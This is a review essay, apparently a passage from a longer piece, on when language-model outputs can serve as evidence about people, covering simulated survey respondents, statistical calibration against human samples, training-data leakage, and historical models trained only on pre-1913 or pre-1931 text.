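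Nobody yet knows whether people's answers would be more varied than the models'. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a model that matched its training text would often do so too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them. A supervised writing session would avoid this problem.

If the corpus is the cause, base models from different companies should already favour the river about as often as writers in an open corpus do. If post-training is the cause, base models should give more varied answers than their post-trained versions. Both studies also removed some unusual answers by drawing each token only from the most probable ones that together made up 90% of the probability. Repeating the test without this cutoff would show how many it removed.

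Companies may also fine-tune their models on similar examples, or on answers written by each other's models, as Olmo 3's developers did with answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. One could fine-tune two companies' base models on the same set of answers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of each on answers from a different group of people. If only the first pair wrote about rivers at the same rate, shared examples would be enough to produce the similarity.

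## Model outputs as evidence about people

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people who say "It's fine" about a cancelled dinner feel hurt. Interviews are expensive, so the researcher asks a model to play 10,000 people of different ages, jobs and personalities, and 62% of the simulated people report being hurt. That figure depends on what people have written about such situations, how developers trained the model and how the researcher worded the prompt. It is evidence about people only if there is some reason to expect real people to answer in roughly the same way.

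### Prediction and estimation

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) sets out the conditions under which economists can draw valid conclusions from a model's output. It treats the model as a black box, so the conditions don't depend on the model's design. In a prediction problem, a researcher uses text to predict an outcome, such as whether a bill will pass, and wants to know how accurate the predictions would be on other bills. In an estimation problem, the researcher has the model measure something in the text, such as each bill's topic, and then studies how that measurement relates to another variable, such as the sponsor's party.

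Prediction requires no training leakage, meaning no overlap between the model's training text and the data used to test it. Leakage makes a model look more accurate than it is if the model does better on documents it has seen and the test contains too many of them.

To look for leakage, Ludwig and colleagues tested GPT-4o on descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. From the descriptions alone, it predicted whether each bill passed the House with 91.2% accuracy and the Senate with 92.5%. So few bills passed that always predicting failure would have been more accurate, at 92.6% and 94.0%. But when given the first half of each description, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word. Telling it to ignore everything after the bill's introduction only lowered this to 330. With 10,000 financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions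 from 60 to 73.

The safest solution is to test a model with fixed, published parameters on documents that appeared after its release. Confidential documents that never entered a public corpus also work. A random sample from a fixed collection, such as all economics papers from 2000 to 2020, gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on that collection even if the model has memorised part of it. This is because memorised papers are about as common in the sample as in the whole collection. The estimate doesn't show how well the model would do on next year's papers.

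Estimation is harder, because a model can label nearly every document correctly and still produce a false result. Suppose 20% of each party's bills concern health. The model finds all the Democrats' health bills but also labels a tenth of their other bills as health, and it misses a quarter of the Republicans' health bills. Although it classifies 92% of Democratic bills and 95% of Republican bills correctly, it puts the share about health at 28% for Democrats and 15% for Republicans, a 13-point difference due entirely to its errors.

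In general,

difference found with the model's labels = true difference + difference in the model's average error

If people label a random sample of the documents, the researcher can estimate the last term and subtract it. In simulations with 5,000 bills, Ludwig and colleagues found that 250 human labels reliably removed the bias. The corrected estimates were also more precise than those from the human labels alone. Without human labels, changing the prompt or the model could reverse the sign of a result.

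Ludwig and colleagues treat simulating respondents as a problem of estimating how people would answer. By this reasoning, the researcher with the 62% figure needs answers from at least some real people. Leakage matters here too, because a model's training text may include a published survey or experiment and its results.

### Outputs as prior beliefs

In *Foundation Priors*, Misra (2025) objects to treating a model's outputs as observations. A user who asks a model for data on ice cream sales in Chicago expects higher sales in summer. If the data show the opposite, the user will probably rewrite the prompt until the data look right. The final data then partly reflect the user's expectations, so using them to test those expectations would be circular.

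Misra therefore regards the outputs as draws from a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing evidence, which both the model's training and the user's prompts have shaped. This is also why the usual measures of uncertainty mean little. The standard error of the 62% figure is about half a percentage point with 10,000 simulated people and a twentieth of a point with a million. But the researcher can generate another million answers for almost no money, and they add no new information about people, so the standard error doesn't measure how far the figure is from the truth.

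Misra still lets synthetic data influence the user's beliefs, and a trust parameter λ controls how much. One common way to discount data is to raise their likelihood to the power λ. With λ = 0.01, 10,000 simulated answers would count as much as 100 real ones. The user has to choose λ, and it is hard to see how to justify a choice without comparing simulated answers with real ones.

### Plausible results and true ones

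A simulated survey may look convincing because it is accurate, or because models are good at producing convincing surveys. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, measure how much a convincing result should change one's mind with a likelihood ratio:

probability of a convincing result if the claim is true ÷ probability of a convincing result if the claim is false

When the two probabilities are equal, a convincing result is not evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI raises the second probability, because training rewards text that people find plausible and does not directly reward truth unless developers build in checks. They cite an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32% of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT for real ones.

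People also tend to underestimate the chance of getting a convincing output when the claim is false. In the paper's illustration, an observer thinks of a convincing output as one of a million possibilities, and so puts this chance at one in a million. The system's outputs are so concentrated that the chance is actually one in 50. If a true claim gives a convincing output 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 45, not the 900,000 the observer supposes. A ratio of 45 raises the probability that a claim is true from 10% to 83%. If the researcher also tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance of a false success rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The ratio then falls to 2.7, which raises the probability from 10% to only 23%.

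These numbers are invented, but researchers can estimate the second probability with a negative control, running the whole procedure on a case where they know the effect is absent. For the dinner study, they could use a situation in which interviews had already found that almost nobody was hurt. Making the output more detailed, or asking another model to grade it, adds no information about people unless that step draws on new data.

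### What a model inherits from people's testimony

A model's answers about people have some basis because it learned from text in which people described their lives and corrected each other's mistakes. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls this inherited support derivative answerability. Live answerability also requires a current route by which a new fact can change the output. For example, the statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead has strong support if it comes from a calibrated instrument, since later checks can expose an error. It has much less support if a model wrote it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports, even if it is true.

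A model can therefore learn a good deal about how people react to cancelled dinners. But if people's reactions change after its training ends, its answers won't change unless it receives new information. Reynolds predicts that each kind of help will improve only some tasks. Looking up records should help when they contain the missing information, so a model that can search recent polls should do better on questions pollsters have asked, but not necessarily on others.

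Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that scientists can rely on a model that sometimes produces false outputs if the workflow around it catches the errors or limits what people infer from them. Rathkopf adds that errors should be judged against the thing under study, not the training data, since an output unlike anything in the data might be a discovery. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, sometimes produces detailed structures where none exist, but biologists know enough about proteins to build workflows that handle such outputs safely. Such workflows require mature knowledge of the subject. No law of psychology rules out a survey result of, say, 62%, so a survey researcher can check a model's answers against little except the answers of real people.

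### Early results with simulated respondents

Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short biographies based on real survey participants and had it answer as those people. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), they reported that these "silicon samples" reproduced both how subgroups answered and how demographics, attitudes and behaviour were related. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), however, found that models' opinions matched some demographic groups better than others. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers could come close to survey averages while varying less than people's answers. The associations between respondents' characteristics and their answers also often differed from the real ones and sometimes had the opposite sign.

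A correct population average is weak evidence that a model can simulate individuals, because the model might estimate that average directly or have memorized a published result. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that simulated publics also have trouble reproducing the correlations between answers to different questions. In one cited study, a standard statistical method without a language model did as well as the best simulated respondents.

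### Validating a model before using it

Many researchers compare a model's answers with people's on some questions and, if they match well, use the model alone on related questions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this validate-then-simulate. This approach is most tempting where human data are scarce, such as for small minorities, elites or people from the past.

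The largest test they describe is Cui and colleagues' comparison of model outputs with 156 published experiments in psychology and management. Models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human study had found none, depending on the model. If one model had both rates, Kamitani and Shirakawa's ratio would be 0.81 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.98, and a significant simulated effect would be no evidence of a human one. The calculation is rough because both figures are maxima and some of the human studies may have missed real effects.

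Simulated effect sizes can still be informative. They correlated with human effect sizes at about 0.5 in these experiments and about 0.85 in 70 survey experiments studied by Hewitt and colleagues, although the models overestimated the effects in both sets. This makes simulations more useful for ranking possible treatments than for deciding whether any of them works.

Models replicate interaction effects, in which the size of one effect depends on something else, such as a participant's age, less often than main effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4 replicated 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions in Cui and colleagues' study. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which covered 133 findings from media research, the rates were 76% and 27%. Interactions are also harder to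 replicate with people, so the models probably don't account for the whole gap.

Success on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Models reproduced 77% of main effects overall but only 42% in studies of socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes research on opinion polls in which models' answers varied too little and had biases that changed from topic to topic, so a correction learned on one topic could make answers on another worse. Memorisation is also a problem, and Hullman and colleagues cite a review in which only one of 53 comparisons between models and people tested the models' predictions on new scenarios.

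### The choice of settings

The researcher also has to choose a model, its settings and how much to say about each simulated person. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 252 combinations of such choices to reproduce the answers of 85 people to two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The two scores had a correlation of 0.26 among the real participants, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With one set of choices, raising GPT-3.5's temperature (a setting that makes outputs more random) from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18.

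With only 85 people, the human correlation between the questionnaires is uncertain. When Cummins repeatedly split them into halves, the correlation in one half typically differed from the correlation in the other by 0.24, while simulated samples typically missed it by 0.26. A typical simulation was therefore about as accurate on this measure as a sample of some 42 people. But the most accurate simulation gave the model no demographic information, so its accuracy did not come from simulating particular kinds of people. Settings that ranked the participants well tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation.

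Cummins then repeated one of Argyle and colleagues' studies with 66 combinations of settings. Agreement between the simulated and human patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tried several settings and kept the most convincing result would be making the kind of selection that Misra warns about, as do Kamitani and Shirakawa.

### Individuals and subgroups

In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared the outputs of four models (two versions each of Claude and Llama) with real people's answers to 10 questions about American social attitudes and 16 about values in 63 countries. They also built a simple lookup table from other respondents' answers. For each person, it predicts the most common answer among people with the same demographics.

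On the American questions, the lookup table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best model matched it and the worst scored 49.6%. On the questions about values, the table got 38.8% right, while the models got 17% to 28%. The models did much better at estimating how the population's answers were distributed, especially when the researchers asked them for the probability of each answer.

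The lookup table had an advantage because it learned from thousands of real answers to the same questions. No such table exists for a new question, so a model might be the only cheap option, but models also seem to do worse on new questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns gave models extensive information about real people and had the models answer as them. The simulated result was within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but up to 12.8 points off on newer or less familiar questions. Newer models and combinations of models did not help. Their report comes from Verasight, a polling firm with an interest in the result.

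Chen and colleagues also found that models greatly exaggerate how much people's identities determine their opinions. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Post-training may contribute by narrowing the opinions that models express. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, a model that always gives each group's most common answer will show 100% agreement in the first group and 0% in the second. This can't be the whole explanation, because the exaggeration also appeared when the models gave probabilities.

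Such errors can change practical decisions. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to choose the demographic group with the most extreme attitude, they chose the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. Larger models were no less prone to exaggeration. In Pew Research Center tests, simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). Errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026).

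A model can be more useful if the researcher already knows the result for the whole population. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures an estimate's accuracy by how many members of a group one would have to interview to match it. On recent polls split by party, using the overall result as the estimate for each group was worth 11 interviews, while estimates from Olmo 3 7B alone were worth 3. A researcher can also ask a model how a group differs from the population and add that difference to the known result. This made Olmo's estimates worth 6 interviews, still fewer than the overall result alone. For GPT and Claude models, the method was worth 14 to 65 interviews when separate calls asked about the group and the population. It was worth more when one call asked about both, because the errors in the two answers then tended to cancel.

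### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Statistical calibration uses the model's errors on a sample of real people to correct the simulated result. In the dinner study, suppose the researcher interviews 200 people chosen at random from the population of interest, and 50% were hurt. The researcher also has the model answer as each of these 200 people, and it gives 60%. The model's figure is therefore about 10 points too high. Subtracting this from the 62% for all 10,000 simulated people gives

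0.62 − (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.52

The estimate is slightly above the 50% from the interviews because the model's answers suggest that the 200 people were a little less likely to be hurt than the whole population. Hullman and colleagues give a more general formula:

estimate = real average − λ × (model's average for the interviewed people − model's average for everyone)

Here λ is the weight on the model's answers. The estimate is 0.52 with λ = 1 and 0.51 with λ = 0.5, and with λ = 0 the researcher ignores the model. The correction works even if the model is badly biased, but it requires that the interviewed people represent the simulated population and that the model was not trained on their answers. It also makes the choice of prompt and model matter less because, as Ludwig and colleagues point out, every choice then gives an estimate of what people would answer, although some estimates are more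 precise than others.

The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. For a simple average with the best choice of λ, interviews with n people become worth

n ÷ (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

interviews, where N is the number of simulated people and r is the correlation between the model's answers and real ones. With r = 0.35, the researcher's 200 interviews are worth about 227. To make them worth 400, r would have to be about 0.71.

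Gains in practice have been about this small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 real ones was at most as useful as having 11,275 real ones. Better models may improve on this, but people's answers are hard to predict, and the same person may answer a question differently on another day. Labelling documents benefits more from calibration, because careful readers mostly agree on what a bill is about.

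### Experiments with groups

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested uncorrected and calibrated simulations on foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. In the original experiments, people made judgments alone, in groups of equals, or as leaders with advisers. One task described the results of policies against an epidemic as either lives saved or lives lost. The others varied the number of deaths in a military incident and who proposed an agreement. To simulate the groups, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o play every member, using profiles from the original survey, and let the members discuss the problem.

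The effects had the same direction in simulated and human groups in five of six comparisons. This supports using simulations to choose which experiments to run. However, GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of these experiments, and the epidemic problem is one of the most famous in psychology, so a new task would be a better test.

The simulations did not show which people respond most to a treatment. Zhu and colleagues used simulated individuals to check 108 possible interactions between a treatment and a personal characteristic. The simulated and human results matched in 91 cases (84%), and in all of these neither showed a significant interaction. The simulations missed all six interactions that were significant in the human data and produced 11 that were not. Always predicting no interaction would have matched the human results in 102 cases (94%).

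Calibration helped little. Using only real answers from a quarter of the participants in the individual experiments, the researchers estimated the treatment effect with an average error of 0.086. Adding simulated answers gave an error of 0.085 when they estimated the best weight for those answers, and 0.100 when they set the weight, λ, to 1. Calibration also did not correct for unrepresentative human samples. When Zhu and colleagues deliberately oversampled certain kinds of people, adding simulated answers reduced the error in 40.7% of trials but increased it on average.

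### Claims that each method can support

An exploratory claim is a claim that a hypothesis is worth testing. In simulate-then-validate, the researcher uses a model to find such hypotheses and then tests the most promising ones on people. False positives can still waste effort, because many real effects are small and models tend to exaggerate effects. The table shows which claims each method can support.

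| Method | Exploratory claims | Averages | Subgroups | Causal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Validate-then-simulate | Yes | Tentatively, for questions like those tested | Only tentatively, after checking each group | Tentatively, for the direction of main effects |
| Simulate-then-validate | Yes | If the human study measures them | If the human study includes enough of each group | If the human study is a sound experiment |
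| Statistical calibration | Yes, but often not worth the cost | Yes, with a representative human sample | Yes, with enough people from each group | Yes, with a sound human experiment |

To estimate a causal effect from a model's answers, a researcher has to compare them with people's answers in both the treatment and control conditions. If the model's answers are 10 points too high in both, the errors cancel and the estimated effect is right. If they are 10 points too high only in the treatment condition, the estimated effect is also 10 points too high, and a researcher who checked only the control condition would miss the error.

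Claims about subgroups need many more interviews. A representative sample of 1,000 people contains only about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of the population, which leaves a standard error of up to 7 points for that group. If the correlation between simulated and real answers is 0.35, calibration lowers that maximum to about 6.6 points. Calibration also requires interviewing some of the people researchers would most like to simulate, who are the hardest to interview.

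## Models trained only on old text as evidence about the past

Nobody can interview people from 1890 about how they felt when a guest cancelled dinner, so researchers cannot correct a model's answers against answers from real people. But a developer can train a model only on text written by then. What researchers can learn about the past from its output depends on which writing survived, how accurately the developer dated it and how the developer taught the model to answer.

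### Why a modern model is a poor witness to 1890

Current models have also trained on Victorian books, but most of their training text is recent, and much of the text about 1890 comes from people who knew what happened next. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, point out that a modern model playing a Victorian has to suppress its knowledge of the twentieth century. A model trained only on Victorian text never had that knowledge.

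Prompting doesn't remove the modern influence. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. A classifier trained to date prose most often placed the results in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt included 20 examples. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, wrote less coherent text, but its dates closely matched those of the real passages.

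After fine-tuning on period passages, GPT-4o-mini produced answers that fooled the classifier, but experts could often still identify the real passage. They were shown one real passage and answers from three modern models, one of them fine-tuned, and asked to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, compared with 25% for each by chance. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that models trained from scratch followed the divisions between periods more closely than fine-tuned modern models did.

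### Dating the documents

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, as described in *A Language Model from 1913*. Nearly 98% of the text came from books in Harvard Library's collections. The researchers removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits, and built the model's list of tokens from the same text.

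Some later text got through the filter because a library may date all of a journal's volumes by the year the journal began, so any journal founded before 1913 could bring in later volumes. Luo and colleagues traced two of the model's answers to such volumes, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Searching for modern words and dates in old text produces false alarms. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. The false alarms included "Stalin" as an ordinary surname in 1914, a 1908 loan that ran until 1968, and a "1989" that was a misread 1289. The search also missed some later text. One source classified books by literary period, which does not show when they were translated, so volumes of Proust translated in the late 1930s stayed in. Documents from this source that are certainly too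 late make up 0.04% of the corpus, and Kocur puts the upper limit at 0.38%.

Dating is harder still for classical Chinese, because the open collections give no publication dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) at first dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. It produced a corpus with little text from after 1644 but some scattered twentieth-century material. When the model was given the Qing emperors' reign names up to the one in use in 1840, it gave the highest probability to the first character of the next reign's name, though that reign started in 1851.

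Liu then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 date 9,643 books from their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters, and deleted paragraphs that contained later reign names or modern editors' phrases. The final model has 983 million parameters and was trained on text from 12,262 books. But when Liu searched this corpus for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used, he found prefaces from the 1840s, a 1921 afterword, 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic, and at least four books that may date from after 1840.

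### Looking for leaks in the finished model

Another way to look for leaks is to measure how much probability a model assigns to descriptions of later events. Luo and colleagues did this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Loss (which is higher for less probable text) rose around the cutoff dates of models trained on old text but stayed roughly flat for a modern Llama model.

A rise in average loss doesn't rule out a few leaks, so the researchers also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. The better of two instruction-tuned versions of TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for 6.2% of events up to 1913 and for one of the 1,168 later events (0.1%). Because the model fails on nearly all the events that its corpus ought to cover, its failure on a later event is weak evidence that the corpus never mentions that event.

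Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, got 34.5% of events before its cutoff right by the same standard and none of those after it. But its developers, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), report in *Introducing talkie* that it has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though they filtered its 260 billion training tokens with a classifier designed to catch anachronisms.

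Liu measured Lüshi-1840's loss on a year-by-year history of the Qing dynasty compiled after 1911. Its loss was 0.96 times that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, for events up to 1820 and 1.33 times for events after 1840. The second ratio is 1.38 times the first, whereas the two are about equal for modern general-purpose models.

To check whether the missing sources caused the rise, Liu trained two smaller models, one with 2.7% more text, mostly later court records. The added text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' losses began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records begin. The test also showed that the main corpus has less text from about 1820 onward, because officials did not compile the court chronicles for 1821 to 1850 until 1856. A model with a nominal cutoff of 1840 may therefore be a poor source on the 1830s. None of Liu's tests on the model detected the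 later material that the search had found in its corpus, so they cannot replace an audit of the text.

### Fine-tuning without modern wording

A base model is awkward to question, but ordinary fine-tuning examples would teach it modern wording and modern ideas of a good answer. Luo and colleagues therefore limited each example response to words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them. Luo and colleagues then trained TypewriterLM to write questions and produced 287,860 more examples. Modern models still helped to choose which examples to keep, so modern preferences could affect the training data even when the wording was old.

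Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. This made Talkie conversational but not very good at following instructions, so they added preference training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and training on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. During the preference training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. An earlier version of Talkie wrote in listicles after this stage.

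If someone asks Talkie how a Victorian host would react to a cancelled dinner, the answer may therefore reflect advice from etiquette manuals and a 2026 model's preferences among replies. Comparing the answer with the base model's continuations of period letters would help separate these influences from that of the main corpus.

### The Chronologic benchmark

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions, and nearly all the right answers, come from 187 texts of the period. Each question specifies a context. For example, one asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, according to a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu. The right answer, from Basu's book, credits Indians with taking the lead. One of the wrong answers comes from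 an 1882 colonial report that credits Macaulay, so an answer can come from the period and still be wrong for the context.

The researchers scored open models by comparing the average probability per token of the right answer with that of each wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the right answer scored highest. The answer to a cloze question is usually a missing sentence or phrase, and the answer to a constrained writing question is a passage that fits a stated context.

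| Model | Cloze | Constrained writing | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Levine and colleagues built the twin with the same architecture and amount of computation as Talkie, but trained it on FineWeb, a modern web corpus. The difference in scores therefore comes from the training text, apart from random variation between runs. The text's date may not be the only cause, because the corpora also differ in subject and genre. The two models were much closer on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities over all questions. Talkie scored 0.157 and the twin 0.163 (lower is better).

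Much of Talkie's lead on cloze questions probably comes from style. Some of the wrong answers are in modern prose, to which a model trained on the web assigns higher probability. Fine-tuning Qwen on only 14.6 million tokens of period text raised its cloze score from 8.6% to 36.2%, though this is very unlikely to have erased what Qwen had learned about later history. A high cloze score is therefore evidence that a model's probabilities fit period prose, but not that the model is free of hindsight.

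Style can still affect meaning. An 1888 medical textbook calls the heartbeat "the real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model called it "the primary driver". All these words existed in 1888, but only the first phrase implies a single cause.

### Why commercial models write better answers

Underwood and colleagues also had models write their own answers. For 520 of the questions, a Claude model judged whether the model's answer was at least as good as the period one. For the 346 harder questions, another Claude model gave partial credit by comparing the answer with several right and wrong ones, on a scale where the average period answer gets 90. They didn't test any Anthropic models, because the judges might have favoured them.

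| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Likelihood scoring tests whether a model's probabilities favour what a period writer wrote, whereas free writing requires only one suitable answer. A reasoning model can work towards that answer step by step, using later knowledge of the period. Free writing also requires a model to understand instructions, which Talkie seems to struggle with even on cloze questions. Poor training text may be another handicap. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on old books transcribed by conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%.

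Training on a century of text also doesn't teach a model to stay in one decade. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen describes asking Talkie 100 times what year it was and getting a median answer of around 1860. Talkie's prose for Chronologic looked about 13 years too modern on average, compared with four years for GPT-6 Astra.

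Underwood and colleagues found that the best commercial models still produce pastiche, with misplaced "thees" and "thous" in dialogue and exaggerated piety in female characters. Yet reasoning models could often identify their own weak answers. When the researchers had a model choose between the real period answer and one of its own that had scored below half marks, it chose the real one 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

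Recognising the better answer is easier than writing one, partly because a single flaw is enough to reject the worse answer, while a writer has to get the facts, attitude and wording right together. Recent models are also good at recognising AI writing, so they may have identified the AI prose without detecting the historical errors. Either way, a multiple-choice test would overstate how well a model can write as someone from the period.

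### Published texts and past minds

When Breen asked Talkie 70 times about its age, profession and home, it nearly always described a man, often in London, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or "gentleman". These are roughly the people who published books in the nineteenth century. Chronologic's developers included women, a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay and Tokyo, but they acknowledge that published writing mostly reflects elite experience. A model could therefore answer all their questions correctly and still misrepresent most people alive in 1850.

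Some behavioural scientists hope that models trained only on old text will reproduce the mentality of past populations. Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that these models represent surviving archives, which depend on who could write, what they wrote and what others kept. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth (2025), in Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, support building the models but warn that they can reproduce colonial hierarchies.

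Historians also infer what people believed from what they wrote, and the two can differ. But a historian reading a letter can ask who wrote it, to whom and why. A model's answer combines the writing of many people and has no author to ask about.

### Historical claims and archival checks

Poibeau distinguishes claims about texts, discourse and populations. In the dinner example, a claim about texts might be that printed letters of apology often used a certain phrase. A model can suggest the phrase, but the historian has to find it in real letters and confirm their dates from the documents themselves.

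A historian might claim that etiquette writers treated a late cancellation as an insult while novelists treated it as a joke. Underwood and colleagues propose testing such claims about discourse by measuring how the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the stated date, country and genre. They consider no current model reliable enough for this. Even with a better model, the historian would need to check that the corpus contains enough of each genre and that actual passages show the same contrast.

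A claim about a population, such as the share of Victorian hosts who felt hurt, needs evidence from outside the model. Diaries and private letters may help, although they too come from people who could write and whose papers survived. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) likewise say that talking to a historical model does not establish what people of the time believed. They used Talkie to study living people. In an experiment with 240 participants, those who interacted with Talkie became less inclined to think people in the past were more moral, compared with those who interacted with GPT-5.5.

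Claims about what people could have foreseen depend most on the cutoff. If a model with a 1913 cutoff predicts a world war, a historian should search its corpus for volumes, prefaces and notes written after 1913 before treating the prediction as foresight. A model's failure to mention an idea is not evidence that the idea was unknown, since TypewriterLM could not correctly date and describe most of the events before its cutoff that it was asked about. The historian would have to look for the idea in the archive, including papers that nobody has scanned.
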